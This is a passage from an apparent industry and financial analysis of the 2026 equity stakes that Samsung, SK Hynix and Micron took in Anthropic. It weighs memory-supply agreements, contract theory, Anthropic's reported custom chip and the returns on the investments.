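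Chey's remarks at the summit fit with Amodei's. Chey said that Anthropic regularly asked about future chip availability as it moved from developing models to building computing capacity. He also said that it had asked SK Hynix for supplies for its own chips (King, 2026, *SK chair says Anthropic asked for supplies to make its own chips*). A customer that keeps checking on availability probably doesn't have a contract that covers all its future needs.

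By the end of July, Anthropic had publicly claimed a supply agreement with each of its three new shareholders. Only Micron announced its agreement jointly with Anthropic, and no quantity was made public for any of the three.

### Who buys the memory in Anthropic's data centres

A contract with a memory maker is most useful to a company that buys memory, and Anthropic usually doesn't, because other companies own most of the machines that run Claude. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, whereas the leases it had signed but not yet begun totalled about $321.4 billion at the end of June.

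Anthropic's largest cloud commitments are at least $121.3 billion to Google and at least $110.0 billion to Amazon, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Adding it Up*. Amazon designs the Trainium chips that Anthropic rents, and it arranges the HBM for them. Google designs its TPUs with help from Broadcom, which negotiates directly with memory makers. Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* that Samsung signed a $200 billion memorandum of understanding with Broadcom in July that includes HBM for Broadcom's accelerators through 2030. A memorandum of understanding records an intention and usually isn't binding. SK Hynix held talks with Broadcom in February about stabilising supply, mainly of HBM.

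Chey said at the summit that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expected the company's memory needs to exceed the available supply. If Broadcom can't get enough HBM, Anthropic's TPUs will arrive late, and an agreement between Anthropic and SK Hynix would prevent this only if it increased Broadcom's allocation.

Anthropic is even further from the memory purchase when it uses Nvidia GPUs. It rents computing capacity from SpaceX and Microsoft, and Nvidia sells the GPUs with HBM from the memory makers already in place. In 2026, Nvidia announced a long-term partnership with SK Hynix to secure a stable supply of the next generations of memory.

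As part of the July agreement, AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). AMD's GPUs also come with their HBM, but a complete rack needs ordinary DRAM and SSDs for its general-purpose processors. Whoever orders the rack may be able to choose the DRAM and SSD suppliers.

The contracts themselves are mostly secret, so the buyers in the table below are inferred from these agreements and from how the industry usually works.

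| Source of computing capacity | Likely buyer of HBM | Likely buyer of DRAM and SSDs | Value of a direct contract to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud | Amazon | Amazon | Low |
| Google's cloud | Google or Broadcom | Google | Low |
| Nvidia GPUs at SpaceX or Microsoft | Nvidia | Owner of the data centre or its server maker | Low |
| TPUs leased through Anthropic Direct | Broadcom or Google | Server maker, perhaps on Anthropic's terms | Moderate |
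| AMD racks | AMD | Rack builder, perhaps on Anthropic's terms | Moderate |
| A chip of Anthropic's own | Anthropic or its chip manufacturer | Anthropic or its server maker | High |

Anthropic could benefit from a contract without taking delivery of any chips. Large electronics companies often negotiate a price and quantity with a component maker and then instruct their assembler to buy on those terms, or they buy the parts themselves and hand them to the assembler. Anthropic could use either method for the servers in the data centres it leases. SK Hynix already supplies server DRAM and SSDs for Meta's data centres, and in February the two companies discussed HBM for Meta's own accelerators.

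HBM is harder to redirect. An accelerator designer spends months testing each supplier's stacks with its own processor before approving them, and the stacks go to the factory that packages the processor, not to the data centre. If Anthropic reserved HBM from Micron for use in TPUs, Google and Broadcom would need to have approved that product. Anthropic would also need a promise that it would receive the finished TPUs, because otherwise its HBM could end up in another customer's machines.

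Anthropic Direct is the part of Anthropic's business where such arrangements make the most sense. Forlini reports that the company has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. The $125.2 billion of lease payments under Anthropic Direct equal 22% or 23% of that amount. These payments are a poor measure of how much memory Anthropic controls, because the hardware can arrive with its memory already installed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. By the time the vehicle bought those chips, someone else had chosen and paid for the HBM.

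An unnamed person in the chip industry told 전 that direct deals between AI companies and memory makers were still small in volume but would gradually grow. The person saw them as an attempt to escape the supply bottleneck at GPU makers. That description fits Anthropic's position. The supply agreements of June and July probably did little for the machines it was renting in 2026, but they could do much more for the data centres it plans to equip itself.

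The stakes may also protect Anthropic from its cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, and Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". If Google ran short of DRAM, it would have to choose between servers for its own use and servers for Anthropic. Google could not divert memory that Anthropic owned, but that memory would help only if Anthropic also had accelerators to use with it.

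### Anthropic's warning to investors

In an amended prospectus on 10 November, nearly six months after the chipmakers invested, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might not get enough memory. 전 reports that Anthropic named SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the dominant producers of HBM and other high-performance memory, and wrote that it had no assurance they could supply enough in time. It warned that other customers might sign exclusive contracts or reserve the capacity first, and that the manufacturers might change how they divide their output.

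Companies selling shares to the public describe every risk they can think of, partly because investors can sue over an omission, so Anthropic's warning is weak evidence that the agreements are bad. But it does count against the strongest version of this view, that the stakes led Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to guarantee all the memory Anthropic needed. With such a guarantee, Anthropic would have had little reason to warn that they might supply that memory to someone else.

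Anthropic benefits from dealing with all three companies, whatever the terms. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, notes that only a few companies, mostly East Asian, supply the chips and memory that Anthropic depends on. Having three suppliers makes Anthropic less exposed to an accident at one factory or a failed generation of HBM from one company. This protection comes from having three supply agreements and doesn't depend on who owns Anthropic's shares.

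### What shares add to a contract

If Anthropic has supply agreements, it isn't obvious why the chipmakers should also own part of it. SK Hynix signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, and there is no sign that it bought shares in all of them.

A five-year contract for memory is bound to be incomplete, meaning that it leaves some future situations unresolved. Nobody can specify the price of a generation of HBM that doesn't exist yet, or list every reason why a factory might produce less than planned. These gaps become dangerous once one party has made an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship. If Anthropic designed a chip around Micron's memory, for instance, Micron could later demand a higher price, knowing that a redesign would take Anthropic a year or more. Klein, Crawford and Alchian analysed this problem, which economists call hold-up, in *Vertical Integration,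 Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978).

Grossman and Hart explained in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in every situation the contract doesn't cover. A company that fears hold-up may therefore buy its supplier outright, though this weakens the supplier's incentive to invest.

The chipmakers' small stakes don't give anyone that kind of power and may not even carry a vote. Anthropic wrote in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its Class N shares carry no vote except where the law requires one, and are held mainly by "strategic business partners." That description fits the three chipmakers, but Anthropic didn't name the holders there. Class A shareholders have little control either, since the founders' company has 50.1% of the general vote and an independent trust can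 elect most of the board.

This leaves the financial incentive. Suppose a chipmaker owns a fraction *s* of Anthropic and could earn an additional profit *G* by selling Anthropic's memory to someone else. If the loss of that memory would reduce Anthropic's value by *L*, the shares make the chipmaker keep its promise only when:

***s* × *L* > *G***

A stake of 0.5% would have cost about $4.8 billion in the Series H. A chipmaker with that stake that could earn an extra $1 billion by selling memory to another customer would keep supplying Anthropic only if diverting the memory reduced Anthropic's value by more than $200 billion, about a fifth of its Series H valuation. A late shipment is very unlikely to do that much damage. Even if one chipmaker had bought all of the roughly 5% available in the round, the loss would have to exceed $20 billion.

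Small stakes can still matter in close decisions. Suppose a factory produces less than planned, and Anthropic and another customer have contracts at similar prices. The chipmaker gains almost nothing by favouring the other customer, so *G* is close to zero and even a tiny stake is enough to make it favour Anthropic. Many allocation decisions in a shortage are probably like this, because the customers have long-term contracts and the chipmaker wants to keep them all. But chipmakers also weigh the size of a customer's future orders, which favours Nvidia.

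The stakes give the chipmakers a reason to honour supply agreements during a shortage, but they give Anthropic no reason to keep buying during a glut, when it can buy the same chips more cheaply elsewhere. An advance payment does give a customer a reason to keep buying, as does a contract that makes it pay for its chips whether or not it takes them. The Korea Times reported that chip executives, investors and analysts were still asking how to stop customers from cancelling long-term deals. Samsung called some of its new agreements "binding", unlike earlier ones, but did not explain what made them so.

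Owning shares may also have given the chipmakers better information. A memory maker deciding whether to build a factory wants to know if Anthropic will still be ordering in 2029, and investors in a private company often see accounts and forecasts that the public can't. This advantage shrank in October, when Anthropic published its prospectus, and as a listed company it must now report regularly to the public.

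Anthropic may have offered the shares as an incentive. Many investors wanted to buy into the company before it listed, and Anthropic gave up little by inviting the chipmakers to join the round. If the chipmakers expected the price to rise, they could have accepted the invitation as partial compensation for giving Anthropic a place in the queue for memory. This explanation doesn't require the shares to have a continuing effect on their behaviour, so it would hold even if the chipmakers sold them. None of the companies has confirmed it.

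### Research on stakes between trading partners

Two large studies suggest that shares can strengthen a business relationship, though under conditions that differ from Anthropic's.

Allen and Phillips (2000), in *Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships*, studied American companies in which another corporation had bought a large block of shares. They measured how the company's share price reacted and how its investment and operating profit changed over the following years. All three rose most when the buyer and the company also had an alliance, joint venture or other business relationship, and the effect was strongest in industries that spend heavily on research and development.

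Memory and AI are such industries, and Micron's agreement with Anthropic combines shares with a joint study and a supply contract. The comparison is weaker on size, because researchers usually define a block as a holding of at least about 5% of a company, and all 31 investors behind the $50 billion together bought roughly that much. Corporations may also choose to buy shares in partners they already expect to do well, in which case the purchase would predict success without causing it.

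In *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships*, Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006) examined more than 10,000 customer-supplier pairs and found that few customers owned shares in the supplier. Stakes were more common where contracts were hard to write, which supports the theory of incomplete contracts, and where the supplier had trouble raising money from other investors. Relationships with a stake also lasted significantly longer, though partners who expect a long relationship may be more willing to buy shares.

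In their data the customer owns part of the supplier, the reverse of the arrangement here. This matters in a shortage because a customer that buys new shares in its supplier can pay for a factory or research that the supplier couldn't otherwise afford. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron instead invested in a company that makes no memory. Their investment did not increase the world's supply, so it could help Anthropic secure memory only by changing who gets the existing output.

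### ASML's share sale in 2012

In the chip industry's best-known precedent, customers also invested in their supplier. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. In 2012 it was developing machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print finer patterns, but the technology was years late and very expensive. Its three largest customers agreed to buy shares and pay for part of the research.

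| | Share of ASML | Price of the shares | Research funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.5 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |

ASML returned the money from the shares to its existing shareholders and used the research funding, about €1.4 billion over five years, to speed up development. The new shares came with almost no voting rights. ASML also promised to sell the resulting technology to every chipmaker without restrictions, so the investors got no priority over their competitors.

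The programme is often remembered as a success because EUV eventually worked. Samsung and TSMC began using it in volume production in 2018 and 2019. Intel, which had bought almost twice as many shares as the other two combined, did not start until 2023, mostly because of its own technical choices and delays. TSMC sold its whole stake in 2015 and still became the largest user of EUV. It got the machines by ordering them early and in large numbers.

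## The view that the stakes win orders and design knowledge for the chipmakers

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were investing in a customer, unlike ASML's customers, who had invested in a supplier to get better machines. The Korean press so mostly discussed what Anthropic might order from them, and usually suggested parts for a chip of Anthropic's own design. A company that makes such a chip, or the memory beside it, could have a customer for years and would learn early what hardware future versions of Claude will require.

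Most of the speculation concerned Samsung. Anthropic had credited the three companies with supplying "logic chips" as well as memory, and only Samsung has a large business making logic chips for others. In July, industry sources told the Korean outlet NewsWorks that Samsung was likely to win Anthropic's orders for this reason, according to Zafar. The sources were reasoning from two sentences in Anthropic's public May announcement, so their prediction adds little to it.

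### Samsung's need for foundry customers

Samsung has more memory orders than it can fill, but its foundry doesn't have enough work. An advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars even when it runs half empty, which helps explain why Samsung's foundry, with about a tenth of TSMC's market share, has been losing money. Two important customers, Qualcomm and Nvidia, moved their leading phone and graphics chips to TSMC in 2022.

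Tesla's $16.5 billion contract, which runs to the end of 2033 and is worth about $2 billion a year, was the first large sign of a recovery. In July 2026 a senior Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn that Tesla's AI5 chip had reached tape-out, when the designer sends the finished design to the factory. The factory, in Taylor, Texas, is late. When Samsung announced the factory in 2021, it planned to start production in 2024. Tesla is also dividing its next chips, AI6 and AI6.5, between Samsung in Texas and TSMC in Arizona, according to Wccftech, the site that published Zafar's report.

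Samsung also makes the Groq 3 LPU, Nvidia's chip for running finished models. Schilling's *Samsung-Foundry* links the company's manufacturing and packaging services to Meta as well as Anthropic.

### Anthropic's chip from April to December 2026

Rumours that Anthropic was designing a chip began in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Forkast reported that in June Anthropic hired Clive Chan, who had been the second hardware engineer on OpenAI's chip programme.

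Samsung's name came up at the start of July. Liu, in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, an exclusive for The Information, reported that Anthropic had begun early-stage work and held talks with Samsung. Anthropic had not yet committed to a design, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*. The next day 박 (2026), in *앤스로픽, 삼성전자 2나노 검토…AI 칩 생산 논의*, wrote that Anthropic was considering Samsung's 2-nanometre process. (Such names label a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

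Less than two weeks later, NewsWorks made a much stronger claim, citing an unnamed insider who said Samsung's foundry had decided to produce Anthropic's chips. On 14 July, Zafar relayed this in English as a contract, but a decision by Samsung does not establish that Anthropic placed an order. The speed is also a reason for doubt, because Anthropic had reportedly not even chosen a design at the beginning of the month, though a company can reserve factory capacity before it finishes one. At the San Francisco summit on 24 July, Amodei declined to comment on the chip.

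Anthropic confirmed the chip project on 5 August. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was building an in-house team and would design the chip together with future Claude models. SiliconANGLE attributes the report of Samsung's involvement to The Information, not to the spokesperson. Two days later, Martindale still called Samsung the "reported" manufacturer.

In October, HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) and Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* made more specific claims. They describe a chip designed by Broadcom and made on Samsung's 2-nanometre process, with a first run of about 200,000. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither names a source at the companies. Design & Reuse wrote that Samsung "may be on the verge" of a deal, three months after NewsWorks had treated the matter as settled.

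The project was still under way in early November, when The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* covered Anthropic's pitch to prospective shareholders. By early December Anthropic had confirmed that it was designing a chip, but neither it nor Samsung is known to have confirmed who will make the chip, on what process, in what quantity or when.

### How a custom accelerator gets made

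Anthropic's engineers decide how much arithmetic the chip should do, how much memory it should have, and how it should connect to other chips. A design partner turns those decisions into a layout of billions of transistors and contributes circuits that a newcomer would need years to develop, such as the connections to HBM. Broadcom does this work for Google's TPUs and already has close financial ties to Anthropic, including $42 billion of notes connected with Anthropic's chip leases, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

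Engineers verify a chip's design before tape-out. If they miss a serious mistake, the foundry may need new masks (the patterned plates used to print the circuits), and the project can lose months. Anthropic hopes Claude can help with verification. SiliconANGLE describes a job posting for simulations in which Claude would learn to test chip designs. The emphasis is on formal verification, which checks a design mathematically under all possible operating conditions.

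The foundry then prints the circuits on silicon wafers, which takes several months on an advanced process. Meanwhile, the HBM supplier has to show that its stacks work reliably with the processor. The last stage is packaging, in which a factory mounts the processor and the HBM side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Samsung calls its version I-Cube, and HardverFokusz.hu reports that Anthropic's chip will use it and that production will take place in South Korea. Samsung can offer the processor, the HBM and the packaging together, which TSMC can't do because it doesn't make DRAM.

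Companies that design their own chips usually hire a team, spend a long time developing the chip with a design partner or foundry, and then produce it in volume, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic Spokesperson says it is building an in-house Silicon team*. AI may shorten the development stage. OpenAI and Broadcom designed OpenAI's Jalapeño chip in only nine months, partly because they automated some of the work. If Anthropic started in July 2026 and worked as fast, it would have a finished design in spring 2027. The chip would then have to be manufactured, tested and packaged, so large-scale use before 2028 looks unlikely.

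### The reported specifications

According to the October reports, the chip would perform about 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, draw 1,300 watts and carry either 192 or 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Both capacities match eight stacks of a standard size, which together supply roughly 9.6 terabytes a second. At that rate, the chip could do about 420 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive.

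That is half the figure for AMD's MI455X. The balance suits decoding, where memory bandwidth limits speed. It also fits the July assessment in *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs* (Liu, 2026) that Anthropic was aiming for cheaper inference (running finished models) rather than top performance.

The memory reported for Anthropic's own chip is close to that of Google's TPU 8i in capacity and speed. Anthropic already has a contract for gigawatts of TPU capacity, so its chip would have to be cheaper than a TPU, or suit Claude better, to be worth developing.

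### What Anthropic could save

Downing's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that serving customers costs Anthropic less than $6 billion a year. If Anthropic's chip handled a quarter of that work 30% more cheaply, it would save at most about $450 million a year. Developing a 2-nanometre chip can cost about that much. But Anthropic's capacity is projected to triple by 2028, and if the cost of serving customers tripled too, the same percentages would save more than $1.3 billion a year.

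Existing contracts limit how much work Anthropic can move to its own chips. It has committed to spend at least $231 billion on Google's and Amazon's clouds, and those commitments would remain even if its own chips were cheaper. Its chips would mostly replace capacity it hasn't bought yet.

A chip of its own could also help Anthropic bargain with Nvidia, Amazon and Broadcom, even if Anthropic never makes many. The newsletter Memorandum gives control as another motive, because a company with its own design decides what to build instead of choosing from what others sell. Liu (2026), in *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*, expected the project to affect what Anthropic buys and how the companies that help design custom chips divide the market.

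### Yield, delay and the size of the order

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall on the wafer at random, a simple estimate is:

**yield ≈ e^(−*A* × *D*)**

*A* is the area of the chip in square centimetres and *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 82%, but an accelerator chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of only 20%. Halving the defects raises the accelerator's yield to 45%. Samsung could therefore do well with phone chips on its 2-nanometre process and still have trouble with Anthropic's chip. Designers reduce the problem by dividing a processor into smaller chips or by including spare circuits to replace faulty ones.

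Delay is risky because the models change. Engineers have to fix the balance of arithmetic, memory and networking a year or two before the chip enters service, and by then Claude may work differently. Designing the chip and the model together reduces this risk, since Anthropic knows its own plans, but researchers can't predict all their discoveries. Even a chip that works can disappoint, as when Meta tested its own inference chip on a small scale in 2022, gave it up and bought Nvidia GPUs.

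Design & Reuse notes that 200,000 units is small for a custom chip project, since these usually run to millions. It suggests that Anthropic is testing whether the idea is viable, because the company would also need its own networking, racks, power supply and cooling. At 1,300 watts each, 200,000 chips draw 260 megawatts, about 2% of the 12 gigawatts that Anthropic has announced with other suppliers.

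The order would also be small for Samsung's foundry. A standard wafer holds about 65 chips of 8 square centimetres. If each accelerator uses one such chip, Samsung would need between 7,000 and 15,000 wafers at the two accelerator yields above. At an assumed $20,000 each, the wafers would cost between $140 million and $300 million, or 1% to 2% of the Tesla contract. The HBM would be worth more, because the accelerators need 1.6 million stacks, which would cost $640 million at an assumed $400 each.

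These numbers are rough, and a successful first chip could lead to much larger orders. But the numbers suggest that NewsWorks' sources were premature in predicting that Anthropic's orders would end the foundry's deficit. HardverFokusz.hu had already reported on 30 September that the foundry's losses could fall considerably, and an unconfirmed order of this size is unlikely to be the main reason.

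### SK Hynix's part in the chip

SK Hynix has no large foundry, so it can gain from Anthropic's chip mainly by supplying the memory. The best evidence that it might do so is Chey's statement in July that Anthropic had asked SK Hynix for supplies for Anthropic's own chips. According to *From models to chips* (Yu, 2026), the request covered early design planning and the purchase of key components.

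Chey spoke on the record and was in a position to know, though he had an interest in making demand look strong. Anthropic hasn't publicly confirmed the request. His account is plausible, because accelerator designers have to choose a generation of HBM early. The choice determines how many connections run along the processor's edges, how much power the package needs and how much heat it has to remove.

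But the statement also suggests that SK Hynix didn't need shares to win this business, because Anthropic approached the chipmaker when it couldn't meet demand from its existing customers.

### Custom base dies

Design knowledge is a better reason for a memory maker to want a close relationship with Anthropic, because of a change in the base die, the chip at the bottom of each HBM stack. Up to HBM3E, memory makers generally built the base die with the same technology as the DRAM above it. That technology is poor at logic, so the base die did little more than pass data along. For HBM4, Samsung makes the base die in its foundry and SK Hynix buys it from TSMC. A base die from a logic factory has room for more complicated circuits, including ones requested by a particular customer.

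For example, a customer can move the memory controller, which organises reading and writing, from the processor to the base die, leaving more of the processor free for arithmetic. The chip company Marvell, which announced a custom HBM design with all three memory makers in December 2024, said its approach could make room for up to 25% more computing circuits. The base die could also compress data or do simple calculations before anything reaches the processor.

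Which of these is worth building depends on how the models behave. A memory maker would like to know how long the typical conversation is, how often the accelerator rereads the KV cache, and whether it runs out of memory capacity or bandwidth first. It would like to know this years ahead, for models that don't exist yet. Only an AI developer can make a good guess, and developers keep most of the details secret.

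Custom base dies appeal to memory makers commercially because they make memory harder to replace. Buyers can usually exchange one company's standard DRAM for another's, which is why prices collapse when the industry makes too much. But a customer whose processor depends on one supplier's base die can't switch until it has redesigned the part. This makes the customer more dependable for the memory maker, but also more exposed to the hold-up problem.

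If the October reports are right that Anthropic's first chip will use HBM3E, little of this applies to that chip. The knowledge would become useful with a later chip, or with accelerators that Broadcom, Amazon or AMD design and Anthropic rents.

The shares also do not give a chipmaker access to Claude's design. The only published arrangement for exchanging such knowledge is Micron's joint study with Anthropic, which is based on an agreement between the two companies. All three memory makers own shares in Anthropic, so any access that came with the shares would not give one of them an advantage over the other two.

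### Orders that came without shares

Foundries regularly win large customers without owning shares in them. The table lists orders from chip designers and what is known about the foundry's stake in each designer when it won the order.

| Chip designer | Foundry | Foundry's stake at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla (AI5, AI6) | Samsung | None known |
| Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD (AI accelerators) | TSMC | None known |
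| Groq (AI accelerator) | Samsung | None known; Samsung invested a year later |
| Tenstorrent (AI accelerator) | Samsung | Samsung had invested two months earlier |

The second row matters most for Anthropic. TSMC makes the main processors in nearly all the accelerators that run Claude, and did so before it owned any Anthropic shares. The accelerators' designers chose TSMC for its technology and its record of delivering.

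Tenstorrent, a Canadian start-up, is the best case for the view that stakes win orders. Samsung's venture fund helped lead a $100 million investment in it in August 2023, and that October Tenstorrent chose Samsung to manufacture a chip. A supplier that helps lead a funding round is an important backer for a young company, which may be a reason to choose it. Anthropic, by contrast, raised $65 billion, had dozens of willing investors and could easily have replaced Samsung's money.

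An offer of scarce HBM would give Anthropic a much stronger reason to place foundry orders with Samsung than a small investment would. In October, Design & Reuse carried a report that AMD's chief executive had visited Samsung to ask for HBM and that Samsung wanted foundry orders in return. Nothing public shows that Samsung has proposed a similar deal to Anthropic.

Samsung could also have sought the order to make Anthropic's chip through Broadcom, without investing in Anthropic. Samsung signed a $200 billion memorandum of understanding with Broadcom in July, and by October the press was naming Broadcom as the chip's designer. A design partner strongly influences the choice of foundry because it has to adapt its circuits to the foundry's process.

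The first rumours of a chip came in April, the investment in May and the reported talks in July. This timing doesn't show whether the investment led to the talks. It may have, or Anthropic may already have been planning a chip and invited investment from the companies it expected to need. In either case, the shares could have helped Samsung's managers get to know Anthropic's, but they didn't oblige Anthropic to order anything.

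### TSMC's purchase in November

TSMC bought its own stake when Anthropic went public. Its board approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Chen's *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). On 19 November, TSMC announced that a subsidiary had bought 6.02 million Class N shares at the public offering price of $83 each, as 钛媒体 reported in *台积电子公司斥资5亿美元认购Anthropic股票*. The purchase gave TSMC 0.03% of Anthropic, according to webindia123's *TSMC invests USD 500 million in Anthropic* (2026).

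TSMC may have invested defensively. Samsung was the reported favourite to make Anthropic's chip, and TSMC may have wanted a closer relationship before Anthropic placed larger orders. That would suggest that the world's most successful foundry thinks owning shares helps win orders. But its stake is only 0.03%, it got no discount, and it made the same commitment to one of Anthropic's main competitors. Parekh notes that at the same board meeting TSMC set up a $500 million investment company for chip start-ups and its own suppliers. The investment looks more like part of a general policy of investing in the AI industry than a bid for one customer's chip.

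Samsung is not among the reported buyers in November's private share sale. RYT9's *TSMC ทุ่ม 1 พันล้านดอลล์ลงทุน Anthropic-OpenAI* (2026) lists Google, Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, but only as examples, so the list may be incomplete. Samsung had also been a shareholder since May and may have seen no need to buy more. Still, if it believed that owning shares would determine who made Anthropic's chip, it had a good reason to buy more just as TSMC became a shareholder. Anthropic can now choose between two foundries that own its shares, and it will probably choose based on price, yield and delivery date.

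## Whether the stakes are a sound investment or suppliers funding their own demand

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron may have bought Anthropic's shares simply because they expected a profit, not for a strategic reason. Anthropic's valuation had more than doubled between February and May, and dozens of investment firms that sell no chips joined the same round.

Critics of the AI industry's finances would call the purchase vendor financing, which makes demand look stronger than it is. It could be both vendor financing and a sound investment, because an investment that props up demand can still make money while that demand lasts.

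### How much the chipmakers invested

Anthropic did not disclose how much Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron invested. *Anthropic's record IPO* (Lee, 2026) describes Samsung's and SK Hynix's investments as "reportedly worth billions of dollars each" but does not cover Micron's.

The size of the round limits how much the chipmakers could have invested. They and 28 other investors put in about $50 billion in total, and the four firms that led the round probably put in the most. The calculations below assume that each chipmaker invested $5 billion, which would have bought 0.52% of Anthropic in May. The real amounts are probably lower, because three investments of that size would make up 30% of the $50 billion.

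In January, SK Hynix put $10 billion into a US company that invests in AI (박, 2026, *SKT, 하이닉스 美 투자법인 지분 취득…4년간 7000억원 출자*). That company could have paid for the Anthropic shares, but this is only a guess.

SK Telecom's stake is easy to confuse with the chipmakers'. The mobile phone company, which is in the same group as SK Hynix, first invested $100 million in 2023 and has now put in about $200 million, according to Lee. Its 38.6 million shares were worth around $3.75 billion after Anthropic's first day on the stock market, nearly 19 times what it paid. It bought some of those shares in the Series H, and its chief executive said it got the chance because it was an early investor, according to *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것* (안, 2026). But most of the gain comes from the 2023 purchase, when Anthropic was worth a tiny fraction of its later value, so the gain is a poor guide to the return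 on shares bought in May 2026.

Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's computer services company, has a separate stake in Anthropic of 89 billion won, or about $67 million, according to *삼성SDS, 앤스로픽 주주 됐다…890억 지분 확보* (서, 2026).

### The return since May

Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for shares in private companies, gives a Series H price of $589.01 per share. According to 전 (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법*, Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September, so the equivalent price today is $58.90.

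Forge also lists about $5.5 billion of the round at $50.48 or $20.93 per share before the split. Amazon paid $50.48 for some of its shares in 2024, and $20.93 appears in several earlier rounds, so that $5.5 billion probably came from older investments converting into shares on terms already agreed. As new investors, the chipmakers almost certainly paid the full price.

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. They closed that day at $97.17, according to 신 (2026), in *앤트로픽에 투자하고 HBM 팔고 클로드 심는다···K기업의 AI 삼각 포석*. On 1 December they were above $110, up from roughly $82 a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

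| | Share price | Gain since the Series H | Value of a $5 billion stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series H, 28 May | $58.90 | | $5.0 billion |
| Public offering, 18 November | $83.00 | 41% | $7.0 billion |
| First day's close, 19 November | $97.17 | 65% | $8.2 billion |
| About 24 November | $82 | 39% | $7.0 billion |
| 1 December | $110 | 87% | $9.3 billion |

Anthropic's total value rose 55%, from $965 billion at the Series H to $1.5 trillion at the public offering. Each share gained only 41% because the company had issued new shares in the meantime, more than a billion of them in the listing itself.

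The chipmakers' gain of 87% in six months is excellent, but they may not be able to sell yet. Shareholders who invested before a listing usually agree not to sell for several months afterwards. The limits on selling SK Telecom's shares are confidential, according to 전, and the chipmakers may have similar terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, also tells investors to expect no dividends, so they can profit only by selling.

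The December share price is an unreliable guide to later prices. It rose by a third in a week, around the time Anthropic joined a large-company stock index. Index funds have to buy whatever enters their index, at any price, which may explain part of the rise.

The shares have also lost a protection they had in May. According to Forge, if Anthropic was sold or closed down, Series H investors had a right to get back the full price of their shares before ordinary shareholders were paid. Such preferred shares normally convert to ordinary ones when a company lists, so a chipmaker that still holds them now takes the same losses as any other shareholder.

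### Record profits to invest

The memory shortage left the chipmakers with more money than they could quickly spend on new factories. Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won on sales of 195.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, according to 조 (2026), in *영업이익 100조 넘은 삼성전자…배당금은 얼마 받나?*. That is about $80 billion at November's exchange rate, so a $5 billion stake would have equaled less than six days of profit. Samsung also paid a dividend of about 30 trillion won for the quarter. Micron's sales reached $54.23 billion in its latest reported quarter, according to International Business Times' *Micron's Earnings Beat Estimates Again as AI Demand Remains High* (2026).

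The stakes probably didn't take money away from memory production, because construction time limits how fast the three companies can expand.

A shareholder in Samsung could still object that Samsung should pay out its spare cash and let shareholders choose their own investments. In May Samsung had a good answer, because it could buy Anthropic shares and ordinary investors couldn't. Since 19 November anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy them, so Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now need another reason to hold the shares, such as an expected benefit to their memory businesses or a belief that they understand Anthropic's prospects better than the market does.

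### The private placement in November

Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold another 313 million shares privately to seven companies for about $26.0 billion. Anthropic (2026) named the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of TSMC. Samsung and SK Hynix were not among them.

All seven buyers paid the public offering price of $83. TSMC spent $500 million, which leaves about $25.5 billion for the other six. Anthropic didn't give individual amounts when it announced the sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that each buyer committed separately and that part of Google's purchase fulfilled an earlier promise to invest.

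The seven companies received Class N shares, which have the same claim on Anthropic's profits and assets as ordinary Class A shares but generally carry no vote. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Class N shares generally convert to Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer. Since the buyer gets voting shares, Micron shouldn't have to accept a lower price for having held Class N.

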